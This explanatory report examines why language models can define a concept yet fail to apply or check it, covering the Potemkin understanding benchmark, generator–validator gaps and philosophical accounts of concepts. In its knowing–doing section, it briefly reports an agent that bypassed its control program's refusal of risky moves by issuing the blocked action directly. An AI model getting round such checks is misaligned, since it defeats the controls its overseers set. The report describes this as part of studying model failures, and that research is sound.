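# Gaps between generating, explaining and applying knowledge in language models

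## What is being compared when a model answers, explains, applies and checks

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots that run on these models can define a term, use it in a new case and judge whether someone else has used it correctly. A person who can do one of these things well can usually do the others, but a language model often can't. Since about 2023, researchers have measured how much a model's performance differs between kinds of task that depend on the same piece of knowledge.

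Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly replied that the first and third lines rhyme and so do the second and fourth. They then asked it to fill in the blank in a four-line winter poem so that the poem followed the scheme. The first line ended in "out," and the third described a lonely cat "sitting" and ended in the blank, so "about" would have fit. GPT-4o supplied "soft," which sounds close to "frost" and "lost," the words that end the second and fourth lines. When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft," GPT-4o answered no.

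It is hard to find one misunderstanding that would produce all three replies. Someone who thought ABAB meant rhyming neighboring lines would have got both the definition and the poem wrong, and someone who couldn't tell whether words rhyme would probably have got the last question wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues go further and claim that no human would give this combination of answers, which needs separate evidence about people.

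The rhyme example matters beyond poetry because people draw broad conclusions from test scores. They treat a good mark on a few dozen exam questions as a reason to trust a student with work the exam didn't cover. Developers now give language models many of the same exams, including the Advanced Placement (AP) tests for American high-school students, and readers of the scores tend to draw the same conclusion. Statistics alone supports a much narrower one. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of AP questions should get about 95% on another sample of AP questions. It takes a further assumption to conclude that the model can also do the other things a student with that mark can do, and the rhyme example is a small case where that assumption fails.

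### Four abilities and four gaps

This report compares four abilities. Answering means responding to a question or task, whether with a number or a whole story. Explaining means stating what a concept is or what rule governs it. Applying means using the concept on a concrete case, by sorting examples from non-examples, writing a new example, fixing a defective one, or acting on what the concept implies. Checking means judging whether an answer is right, including one the same model has just produced. Researchers have described four gaps between these abilities, mostly studying each gap separately.

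In an explaining–applying gap, a model states or defines a concept correctly but fails to apply it to a concrete case. For example, GPT-4o correctly defined the ABAB rhyme scheme but then supplied the word "soft" where it didn't rhyme.

A generation–understanding gap appears when a model produces good work of some kind but does worse than people at selecting such work or answering questions about it. In an example from *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a compelling story about three friends building a house, in which the friends spend years sketching designs. When the researchers questioned GPT-4 about the story, it answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

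The generator–validator gap is a disagreement between a model's answer and its own judgment of that answer. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from September 2023, in which ChatGPT gave 15 as the answer to 7 + 8 but answered "False" when prompted with "7+8=15, True or False." Developers use models to classify text and to score other models' answers during training, so a model that writes well but judges badly can pass its bad judgments on to the models being trained.

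A model has a knowing–doing gap when it states the right action, or the facts that determine it, and then acts otherwise. The gap appears in agents, which are models connected to software that carries out their output as actions. *BALROG* (2024), a set of tests built on games, includes NetHack, an old dungeon game in which rotten food can blind or kill the player's character. Models showed extensive knowledge of the game when given a questionnaire about such dangers, but agents running on them often ate rotten food anyway. Newer models still act against what they know. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 played NetHack with a control program that refused risky prayers (praying heals a character only in serious trouble, and only if the last prayer was not recent). Early in the experiment, the agent bypassed its own check by typing the prayer directly into the game, and died.

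Only the generator–validator gap can be detected without knowing the right answer. Had ChatGPT answered 16 and then judged "7+8=16" to be true, it would have made a mistake but shown no gap. A model can therefore be coherent, meaning that its answers, explanations, applications and checks of one concept agree, without being correct. For example, a model that approves its own faulty proof is coherent on that point. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a serious case from research mathematics. It reports that an internal OpenAI model had overlooked mistakes in 11 of the company's preprints. A separate checking system, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes in all 11.

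Measuring each of the other gaps requires an outside standard. For an explaining–applying gap, someone has to grade both the model's definition of a concept and its use of it. A knowing–doing gap requires an independent judgment of which action was better. For a generation–understanding gap, the standard is human performance, since a model might do worse at answering questions about a story than at writing one simply because the questions are hard. *The Generative AI Paradox* measured human performance on some of its tasks, but assumed without testing that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

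### What the model has to work with

How a model produces text decides what these comparisons can mean. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unbelievable" might split into "un," "believ" and "able." The list of possible tokens, the vocabulary, typically runs to between 50,000 and 200,000 entries. Liu writes the whole model as a function,

p_θ : V^Fin → Δ(V),

where V is the vocabulary, V^Fin the set of finite sequences of tokens, and Δ(V) the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. In words, text goes in and a probability for every possible next token comes out. The θ stands for the model's parameters, the very large collection of numbers that training has adjusted.

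To write a sentence, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end or the output reaches a length limit. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers outside the field, gives an example of one step. After the words "The study found that," a model might assign 8% to "participants," 6% to "women," 5% to "men," and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

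The picking is called sampling, and it usually involves chance. Raising a setting called temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. Because of chance, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Another attempt at the winter poem might have produced "about." A single contradiction between two answers is therefore weak evidence, so researchers look at rates over hundreds or thousands of questions.

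The prompt is the text the model receives, such as instructions, examples, a question or a long document. It has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once, which was 400,000 for GPT-5 (2025). The parameters stay fixed during ordinary use, so anything specific to the current task has to come from the prompt or from the tokens the model has written since.

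So a model answers each separate query with no memory of the last one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that its service is stateless by default and that they must send the full conversation with each request. A chat seems to have memory because the earlier text is sent again. Chat applications may also store notes from past conversations and add them to the prompt, and Anthropic has a trial feature that holds a conversation on its servers for a short time so that developers need to send only the new messages. In both cases, only text is stored. Anthropic also tells developers that they can write the earlier "replies" in a conversation themselves instead of using Claude's.

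Checking an answer in a separate query is a different test from checking it in the same conversation. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether each was a genuine example. The second query didn't say where the example came from, so the model had to judge it much as it would judge someone else's text. In the same conversation, the earlier answer and any argument for it are part of the prompt and influence what the model writes next. In Liu's experience, models tend to accept proofs they have written, and self-checking reduces errors only mildly. For this reason, the checker in Rethlas, a theorem-proving system Liu describes, starts afresh each time and is given the written proof and its references but none of the work that led to it.

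In most of this research, the "generator" and the "validator" are the same model given two different prompts. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines the generator as p_G(y | x), the probability of writing response y to prompt x, and the validator as p_V(v = 1 | x, y), the probability of judging y valid given x and y. These probabilities can differ even in a model that makes no mistakes. If a question has fifty good answers, the generator has to divide its probability among them, while the validator can give each one a probability of 1. The paper therefore counts a model as consistent when the generator gives probability to all the responses that the validator accepts and to no others.

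### Written working and the form of the question

A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. If it answers an arithmetic question directly, it may have to produce the result in one or two tokens, and the computation behind each token is limited because the text passes through a fixed number of processing layers. Written steps become part of the text from which the model produces the next token, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Researchers first got models to do this by putting worked examples in the prompt. Developers then began to train for it by rewarding models for correct final answers in mathematics, coding and logic. This training produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Some let the user choose how much of this they do.

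If a model is allowed to reason for a page before defining a concept but must classify an example with a single "yes" or "no," the two tasks differ in how much reasoning they allow as well as in the ability they test. Either difference could cause a gap between the results.

The format of the answer raises a similar difficulty. When a model writes its own reply to an open question, a person or another program has to grade it. Multiple-choice answers are trivial to grade, but factors other than the model's knowledge can influence its choice. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* (2024) describes a trial of 11 models in which changing the order of the options could affect performance. Comparisons of generation and understanding often mix the two formats, testing generation with open writing and understanding with multiple choice. Li and colleagues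 used a two-option question for some of their checks and shuffled the options so that a preference for "A" would not be mistaken for agreement.

### Correcting for guesses

Multiple choice also rewards guessing. On a yes/no task a coin gets half the answers right, so an error rate of 50% is as bad as knowing nothing, and 27.5% is worse than it looks. Mancoridis and colleagues correct for this by dividing the error rate by the rate that guessing would give:

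0.275 / 0.5 = 0.55.

On this scale, 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than chance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90 of 200 yes/no questions and guesses at random on the other 110. About half the guesses will be wrong, which makes about 55 errors, or 27.5% of the 200 questions. The corrected figure is 0.55, which is the share of questions the model guessed on.

Real models may make systematic errors, such as regularly mistaking near rhymes for full rhymes, rather than guess at random. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two. The score can also exceed 1. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged game-theory examples it had written, its corrected score was 1.04, meaning it misclassified 52% of them. The standard error was 0.10, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing.

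The correction applies to some tasks and not others, which makes the scores easy to misread. The 0.55 above is the overall figure that Mancoridis and colleagues report for seven models sorting examples of concepts they had correctly defined, and it corresponds to 27.5% wrong answers. The figure for writing new examples and for editing existing ones is 0.40, which is the uncorrected share of failures, because random guessing would not produce a correct answer in those tasks. The models therefore did best at sorting, although the published figures make it look like the weakest of the three skills.

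## Coherence across tasks as a criterion for having a concept

Comparing a model's definition of a rhyme scheme with its poems makes sense only if someone who has the concept should be able to both define it and use it. Researchers who make such comparisons assume that whoever has a concept can answer questions about it, explain it, apply it and check other people's uses of it, and that the results will be consistent. Teachers rely on this assumption whenever they mark an exam, and philosophers argued about parts of it for decades before language models existed. The philosophers didn't all have the same abilities in mind, and some of them would reject part of the test.

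### Coherent, correct, or both

English-speaking schools usually teach that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Poets often ignore the count, but the classroom rule makes a good example because anyone can check it. Take this poem:

Old snow on the roof /
a crow knocks it all down at noon /
the cat looks up, wet

The middle line has eight syllables, and would have seven without "all." Suppose Ana believes that haikus run 5-8-5. She states that rule, writes poems that follow it, and accepts this poem as a haiku. Ben states the rule as 5-7-5 but, like Ana, writes 5-8-5 poems and accepts this one. Clara states the rule as 5-7-5, and writes and accepts 5-7-5 poems.

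| | States | Writes | Accepts | Tasks done correctly | Pairs of tasks that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5-8-5 | 5-8-5 | 5-8-5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Ben | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 5-8-5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Clara | 5-7-5 | 5-7-5 | 5-7-5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Ana is coherent but wrong, Ben is incoherent, and Clara is coherent and right. Ben is more accurate than Ana, but Ana is probably easier to teach. Her poems follow from the rule she believes, so a teacher who corrected that rule in one sentence might fix her answers on all three tasks. The same correction wouldn't help Ben, because he can already state the right rule.

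Asking only for the definition wouldn't distinguish Ben from Clara. Having Ben judge his own poems wouldn't reveal the difference either, because his judgments agree with his writing. His incoherence shows only when someone compares his poems or his judgments with his definition. A test for a generator–validator gap can therefore miss an explaining–applying gap.

Ben may be bad at counting syllables. A tester can find out by asking him how many the middle line has. If he answers eight, miscounting no longer explains his verdict. Asking GPT-4o whether "out" rhymes with "soft" similarly tested whether it could judge the rhyme.

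### Stating a rule and following it

Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) describes a chess pupil much like Ben. A strong player teaches the pupil every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil memorizes them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. Ryle was arguing against philosophers who thought that to act intelligently is to consider some true statement and then act on it. On their view, it is hard to see what the pupil lacks.

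They could reply that he lacks one more truth, about how to use the maxims. Ryle answered with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this and still can't see that the conclusion follows, so the teacher adds another statement, and this can go on forever. However many statements the student accepts, he still has to draw the conclusion, and that is an ability. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule is knowing how to do something. People show that they know it by following it, and by noticing and correcting mistakes.

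Ryle thought much the same about plain facts. Someone may have memorized the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a list. If he can't use it to work out how far Oxford is from Nettlebed when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, and can't criticize other people's wrong estimates, Ryle would say that he no longer really knows the distance, but has it as a museum exhibit rather than as a tool he can use.

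Ryle therefore requires applying and checking, but not explaining. He treats applying and checking as the knowledge itself, not as signs of something behind it. He thought that giving good advice takes extra skills, such as the ability to express oneself, and that some people can advise well and act badly. He gave himself as an example, since he had often talked himself into smoking less while lighting his pipe. He also described know-how as a disposition, a settled tendency to perform well, and such a tendency can survive an occasional lapse.

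Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), considered how many lapses are too many. He imagined teaching a pupil to write the numbers from 0 to 9. If the pupil writes them in random order, the lesson can't continue. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, swapping each pair, we are tempted to say that he has understood wrongly, as Ana has. Wittgenstein saw no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes. He also thought we say a pupil has mastered the series only when the pupil often gets it right, and that nobody can state how far the pupil has to continue it first.

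Producing the formula isn't enough either. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another looks for the pattern. The second person might think of the formula

aₙ = n² + n − 1,

or notice that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just carry on writing. The formula could come to mind without any understanding, and a person could continue correctly without it. Wittgenstein held that the application remains a criterion of understanding, and warned against picturing understanding as a hidden mental process. What justifies someone in saying "now I can go on" is the surrounding circumstances, such as having learned algebra and used formulas like this before. If he then gets stuck, we may say that he was wrong, or that he could have gone on a moment ago and now can't. Wittgenstein thought that the right description varies from case to case, so one failure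 doesn't refute understanding by itself.

Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 and has passed tests on numbers up to 1000. Asked to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he understood "add 2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000." His answers then match the rule as he understands it, even when he checks them, and the earlier tests could not have revealed the difference because they stopped at 1000.

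Wittgenstein's example is a problem for any measure of coherence, because any series of answers fits some rule. Suppose Ben doesn't count the word "all" when he counts syllables. By his count the crow poem is 5-7-5, so his verdict agrees with his definition. To call him incoherent, a tester has to assume that he means what other people mean by "syllable" and "seven." Wittgenstein thought that all communication needs this kind of agreement, in judgments as well as definitions. So even a test of pure coherence depends on the person getting some things right.

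### Which abilities make up understanding

Later philosophers were more specific about the abilities. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), listed six that belong to understanding why something is so. Suppose faulty wiring burned down a house. Someone who understands why can

- follow another person's explanation of the fire;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude from the faulty wiring that a fire was likely;
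- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as an overloaded socket;
- name the wiring as the cause, given that there was a fire;
- name the cause in a similar case.

A small child whose parents say "it was the wiring" may know the cause but have hardly any of these abilities. Hills holds that understanding consists of them. She allows that people have them to different degrees and requires them only in the right circumstances, so a mistake made in a panic needn't count. Her list covers explaining and applying but doesn't include checking separately. It also concerns reasons, so it fits the concept of a haiku less well. The fact that a poem has seventeen syllables doesn't explain anything.

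The philosopher Robert Brandom, building on Wilfrid Sellars, argued that responding correctly to something isn't enough to have a concept of it. A thermostat reacts to cold, and a parrot could learn to squawk "cold" at the same temperature, but neither understands what cold is. A person who reports that it is cold also has what Brandom describes as practical mastery of inferences. The person can tell what follows from its being cold and what would show that it is. With haikus, this would mean not just sorting poems correctly but also inferring from "it's a haiku" that the poem has three lines, and from a fourth line that it isn't one. For Brandom, as for Ryle, having the concept consists in this mastery. People can master a subject and still make mistakes in it, so one bad inference would only weaken the case that someone has the concept.

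Gareth Evans proposed a stricter condition, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). As *The generality of particular thought* puts it, anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, and that *b* is F, for some reasonable range of other things and properties. If Ana can think that the crow poem is a haiku, and knows what a limerick is, she must also be able to think that the crow poem is a limerick and that some other poem is a haiku, even if those thoughts are false.

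This condition is necessary, so a thinker who really couldn't form one of those thoughts would lack the concept. But a wrong answer doesn't show that inability. Ben can think that the crow poem isn't a haiku, even though he doesn't believe it. It would therefore be hard to show from a language model's mistakes that it fails Evans's condition. The condition is also contested. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for the strong version and defends a weaker one.

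### What teachers count as understanding

Teachers have to judge from a few answers whether a student has understood. In 1956 the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published a classification of educational goals that teachers still use. Its six levels are knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation, and each was intended to depend on those below it. On this view, a student who can recite a definition but can't apply it has just reached a low level, which is ordinary, while it would be surprising for a student to evaluate well but fail at the easier tasks.

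Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl led a 2001 revision that loosened this order. It put recalling a definition under "remember" and explaining, classifying and giving examples under "understand." In both versions, reciting the haiku rule is among the least demanding tasks for a student. Bloom's levels help a teacher choose questions and interpret the answers as evidence, and a single failure suggests where a student needs work, but they don't define understanding.

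In *What Is Understanding?*, the education researcher David Perkins defined understanding as the ability to think and act flexibly with what one knows, for instance by explaining, justifying, extrapolating and applying. He contrasted this with the common view that understanding is a mental picture or model and that good performance is only a sign of having one.

Perkins argued that a mental model isn't enough for understanding. A student may picture electricity as water in a pipe but be unable to use that picture to work out what a resistor does. People who know their neighborhood well can still give bad directions. If someone replies that "having a model" includes being able to work with it, Perkins considers the argument won, because understanding then depends on that ability. A mental model isn't always necessary either, since people produce and correct sentences in their native language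 without being able to state its grammar.

For Perkins, a task tests understanding only if it goes beyond routine, and what is routine depends on the person. A physics problem that stretches a high-school student may be routine for a graduate student. One teacher asked a class to invent a classification system for the contents of a junk drawer. This was a good test because it was new to the students, but it would have been a poor one if they had already done it five times.

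Such tasks are harder to find for a language model, because its training covers far more text than anyone could read. Defining a haiku, for example, is entirely routine. The Carnegie Foundation's *The Assessment of "Understanding"* recalls a graduate-school exam question that asked students how they would explain factor analysis, a statistical method, to their mothers, and says that answering it required thinking about what the method really meant. A model may have seen dozens of beginners' guides to factor analysis in training, so the same question could be much less demanding for the model.

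Perkins considered all understanding partial and expected uneven performance across tasks. For example, students who can explain the causes of the Boston Tea Party may struggle to relate it to a modern protest. On his view, failing one task shows that someone's understanding is limited but doesn't show that they have none.

### Misconceptions that pass and experts who fail

Ana's case shows that coherence isn't sufficient for having a concept. Many people have a more serious misconception of the same kind, that heavy objects fall faster than light ones even without air resistance. A student who believes this can state it as a law, use it to make predictions, and mark other students' answers by it without contradicting themselves.

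One could object that Ana does have the concept of a haiku, along with a false belief about haikus. Tyler Burge argued for this view in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) with the example of a patient who thinks that arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, and the patient gives up the belief when his doctor says so. Burge concluded that the patient had the concept of arthritis all along, because he was using the word as part of a community that settles its meaning. Ana would have the concept of a haiku for the same reason. Even so, she doesn't know what a haiku is in the sense that matters to her teacher, and her teacher can't tell this from her coherence.

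Requiring correct answers as well improves the criterion but still doesn't guarantee that a model has the concept. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a man who can't read Cyrillic memorizes a Russian sentence and recites it correctly while looking at the printed words. To discover that he can't read the script, a tester has to give him a sentence he hasn't seen before.

Skilled people create the opposite problem. Ryle thought that experts in a discipline can't tell us what they know and can only show it, and that a clever cook may never have considered a general principle of cooking. Wittgenstein mentioned calculating prodigies who get the right answer but can't say how, and asked whether we should really say that they don't calculate. In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) draws on an established theory that practice turns strategies a person once followed step by step into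 automatic routines, which the person often can't consciously inspect. An expert may therefore explain a skill less well than someone who has just learned it.

Perkins distinguished enactive understanding, which people show by doing something well, from reflective understanding, which includes being able to talk about it. Native speakers have an enactive understanding of grammar, and linguists have a reflective understanding as well. A test that requires an explanation measures reflective understanding, so people with only enactive understanding will fail it.

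An expert who says "I don't know how I do it" hasn't contradicted himself, but one who gives a wrong explanation can. Many English speakers will say that "an" goes before words that start with a vowel, and then correctly write "a university" and "an hour," because the choice depends on sound, not spelling. Their stated rule conflicts with their practice, which makes them as incoherent as Ben, but here the practice is right and the rule is wrong, and nobody would conclude that they don't know how to use "an."

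Ben's case seems worse because people learn what a haiku is differently from how they learn to use "an". Children pick up "an" from thousands of examples, and the rule is a rough summary that comes later. Most people learn what a haiku is from the rule, which settles nearly every case. If someone can state that rule and count syllables but ignores the rule, it is hard to see what else could be guiding them. Chess maxims leave so much open that it is not unusual to know them well and still play badly. The demand for coherence is therefore most reasonable for concepts with a short, decisive definition, such as a rhyme scheme, and least reasonable for skills such as chess or telling jokes.

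Language models learn both the rules and the examples from text, so it isn't obvious which of these comparisons fits them. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) proposes borrowing methods that scientists developed for studying animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. It suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. These patterns may draw attention to parts of what we mean by "concept" that earlier research hardly noticed. Agreement between explaining, applying and checking could be one such part. Ryle, Wittgenstein and Perkins each discussed some of these abilities, but none set out the full criterion that researchers now apply to models. How closely people meet it is an empirical question.

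### What a tester has to decide

Testing for this criterion requires choosing which abilities to include. A tester who follows Ryle can leave out explanations, while one who follows Hills can't. Brandom's account calls for questions about what follows from a concept, which simple sorting tasks don't include. The choice affects who passes. The person who misstates the rule for "an" fails if the tester asks for the rule and passes otherwise.

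The number of questions matters because even competent people slip. Suppose Clara gets 5% of yes/no questions about haikus wrong through haste. Her chance of a perfect score on 20 questions is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Suppose Clara understands a concept but has an independent 5% chance of a slip each time she answers a yes/no question. On a 20-question test, a tester who treated one failure as proof that she lacks the concept would be wrong about her almost two times in three. With a pass mark of 17, she would pass about 98% of the time, and someone flipping a coin would pass about 0.1% of the time. Slips can also make her look incoherent. If she answers a question and later checks her answer, the two verdicts will differ in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of cases. Testers should therefore expect a small amount of disagreement from a person who understands the concept but is sometimes careless.

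Any such pass mark is partly a convention. Wittgenstein argued that it makes no sense to ask which word a pupil learning to read really read first, unless someone defines it, for example as the first word in his first run of 50 correct ones. A pass mark can also hide a systematic mistake. If only three of the 20 poems have an eight-syllable middle line and the rest are easy, someone who can't tell 5-8-5 from 5-7-5 makes three mistakes and passes. The tester needs to include enough difficult cases and check which questions went wrong as well as how many.

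The last choice is what help to allow. Ryle gave two reasons why his chess player might fail despite knowing all the maxims. The right maxim might not occur to him when he needs it, or it might occur to him but he might not see how to use it. Letting him keep his notes on the table removes much of the first difficulty but not the second. A tester can do the same for a language model by putting the definition it gave in the prompt, since a separate query wouldn't include it. If the mistakes then disappear, the model could apply the rule but wasn't doing so without the reminder.

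Thinking time makes a similar difference. Someone who identifies haiku by counting syllables on her fingers may classify every poem correctly given a minute, but get half of them wrong given two seconds. Which result counts depends on whether the test is meant to measure knowing what a haiku is or recognizing one at a glance.

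## Defining a concept correctly and failing to use it

Mancoridis and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o the winter poem, ran the most detailed test of the gap between explaining a concept and applying it. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, along with a theory of why short exams work on people. A teacher can usually find out whether a student knows what a haiku is by asking a few questions. According to the theory, this is because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. If a language model can misunderstand haikus in some other way, the same questions may not reveal it.

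### Keystones and potemkins

The theory starts with X, the set of all strings (pieces of text) that are relevant to a concept. A string might be a possible definition or a possible example. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f : X → {0, 1},

which gives 1 to the strings that count as valid and 0 to the rest. Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains the interpretations that people can have, so every member of F_h other than f* is a human misunderstanding.

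The leap year rule is a small example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. Suppose people misread this rule in only three ways. Some forget the exception, some think no century year is a leap year, and some think every even year is one. The table shows which of four years count as leap years under each interpretation, with 1 for "leap year."

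| Interpretation | 2000 | 2024 | 2026 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule (f*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every fourth year | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every fourth year, but never a century year | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every even year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A language model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher who asked about 2024 and 2026 would learn little, because two of the three misreadings give the right answer for both. Asking about 2000 and 2100 works better. Each misreading gets one of those years wrong, so a person who gets both right must have the correct rule. Neither year is enough without the other. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Formally, it is a minimal set S of strings such that

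if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

The model in the last row answers both keystone questions correctly but denies that 2024 was a leap year. None of the people in the example would give that combination of answers, so a teacher would have no reason to look for it. A model like this has potemkin understanding, and the string it gets wrong, here 2024, is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

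Asking for a definition can be enough to test whether someone understands a concept. If only people who have learned the correct rule can state it in full, a teacher can ask for the rule and doesn't need to test them on examples.

Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone is a valid test of models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, equals F_h, the set that people can have. It would also be valid if models had only some of the human misunderstandings, since it catches all of them. The keystone can fail only if models have a misunderstanding that people don't.

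The argument therefore depends on knowing what is in F_h. A student who memorized the answers for 2000 and 2100 from a textbook and guessed about other years would pass the leap-year exam without knowing the rule. If the table included that student, the two years would not be a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test any people, so they assumed which mistakes people make.

The theory also treats an interpretation of a concept as fixed. Taken literally, the definition would count a single wrong judgment as potemkin understanding, even if it resulted from random sampling. The benchmark avoids this problem by reporting how often models fail instead of classifying each model as understanding or not.

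### The define-and-use benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts. Twelve are literary techniques, such as the haiku, the slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and the paradox. Nine come from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. They include zero-sum games and Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The other eleven are psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it.

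Seven models (Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) first defined each concept, then used it in three tasks. They classified examples as instances of the concept or not, and generated new instances that met extra constraints. They also edited examples so that they became instances or stopped being instances, for example by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

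The right answers came from different people in different fields:

| | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining | Graded by the researchers | Graded by the researchers | Graded by the researchers |
| Classifying | Researchers' own examples and recent competition poems | Examples by economics PhD students | Reddit posts labeled by psychologists |
| Generating | Graded by the researchers | Checked by a program | Graded by psychologists |
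| Editing | Graded by the researchers | Checked by a program | Graded by psychologists |

The competition poems were newer than the models' training data, so no model could have memorized them. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A majority vote of three psychologists decided whether each post showed a given bias.

The models defined concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). The potemkin rate is the share of later questions that a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. Overall, this rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

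One model defined the sunk cost fallacy correctly, but when asked to add a line to a post so that the writer would commit the fallacy, it added "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this," which is close to the opposite of the fallacy. Another model offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but couldn't name a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would have worked. Mancoridis and colleagues picked these cases as mistakes that people wouldn't make, so the cases don't show how common such failures are.

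### The raw error rates

Only the classifying rate includes the correction for guessing, so the raw error rates are 27.5% for classifying, 40% for generating and 40% for editing. At least one critic has halved all three published figures to undo the correction, which wrongly halves the error rates for generating and editing. The paper's table captions mention rescaling only for classifying, and the detailed results confirm this. GPT-4o wrote one example for each of the nine game-theory concepts, and its published failure rate was 0.78, or seven out of nine. If that rate had been doubled, the actual number of failures would have been three and a half, which is impossible.

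The conference proceedings version of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper has a second inconsistency. It gives the overall classifying rate as 0.44 in the main results and 0.55 in the appendix. The seven models' rates average 0.55, so 0.44 is probably a misprint.

The overall rates also hide large differences between fields. Averaging the published results over the seven models, and undoing the correction for classifying, gives these error rates:

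| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Models were best at recognizing examples from game theory and worst at producing them, while the reverse was true for psychological biases. If the errors came only from a general inability to use concepts that a model can define, the same tasks should be hard in every field. The reversal suggests that the results depend heavily on how each task was built and graded.

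### How much the benchmark can bear

The game-theory generating task required much more than an example of the concept. One prompt called for a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes that no player can improve on without making another worse off. Another called for a game whose equilibrium had one player choosing the first action with a specified probability. Meeting these conditions takes some algebra, which a model can fail at even if it understands the concept. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed on every concept they attempted.

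One of the prompts may have been impossible to satisfy. It required a symmetric game in which all the numbers in the combined payoff table were different, regardless of which player they belonged to. But the players in a symmetric game face the same choices with the same rewards, so each number has to appear at least twice. Taken literally, the constraint rules out every symmetric game. With only nine game-theory examples per model, a single faulty prompt adds 11 percentage points to the failure rate.

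The literary prompts combined three random constraints on theme, form and vocabulary. For example, a model could be told to write a Shakespearean sonnet about anger that used no pronouns and included the word "nectar." Most people who can define a sonnet would struggle to write one like this. Because the graders checked the constraints as well as the concept, a good sonnet that contained one pronoun could count as a failure to apply the concept of a sonnet.

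Classifying has no such constraints, but it needs reliable labels. The game theory labels are the most trustworthy because the concepts have exact definitions. Psychological biases are much less clear-cut. In one of the Reddit posts, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend guards her phone and avoids talking about herself. The psychologists had to decide whether he was showing naive cynicism, the assumption that other people act from selfish motives. Reasonable readers could disagree, and a two-to-one vote counted the same as a unanimous one. The survey also gave the psychologists a definition of naive cynicism, but the models' question, as the paper quotes it, only named the bias.

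Once Claude 3.5 Sonnet had defined a bias correctly, it made no mistakes in writing passages that showed the bias or in editing posts to add or remove it, though there were at most 11 examples of each task. Yet it disagreed with the majority label on 31% of its classifications. It would be odd for a model to be able to produce biases on demand but not recognize them, so some of the disagreement probably comes from posts that have no clear answer.

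Grading the written examples was difficult too. For the generation task, the main text describes the labels as a majority of experts, but the appendix describes six psychologists who each judged 14 passages. That would make 84 judgments of 77 passages, too few for a majority vote on most of them. Some of the published failures are also debatable. One model had to add a line showing the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you. It wrote that the speaker felt all eyes were on them, "even though I know they probably aren't." The graders marked this wrong, presumably because the speaker recognizes the overestimate, but many people would call it a fair description of the bias.

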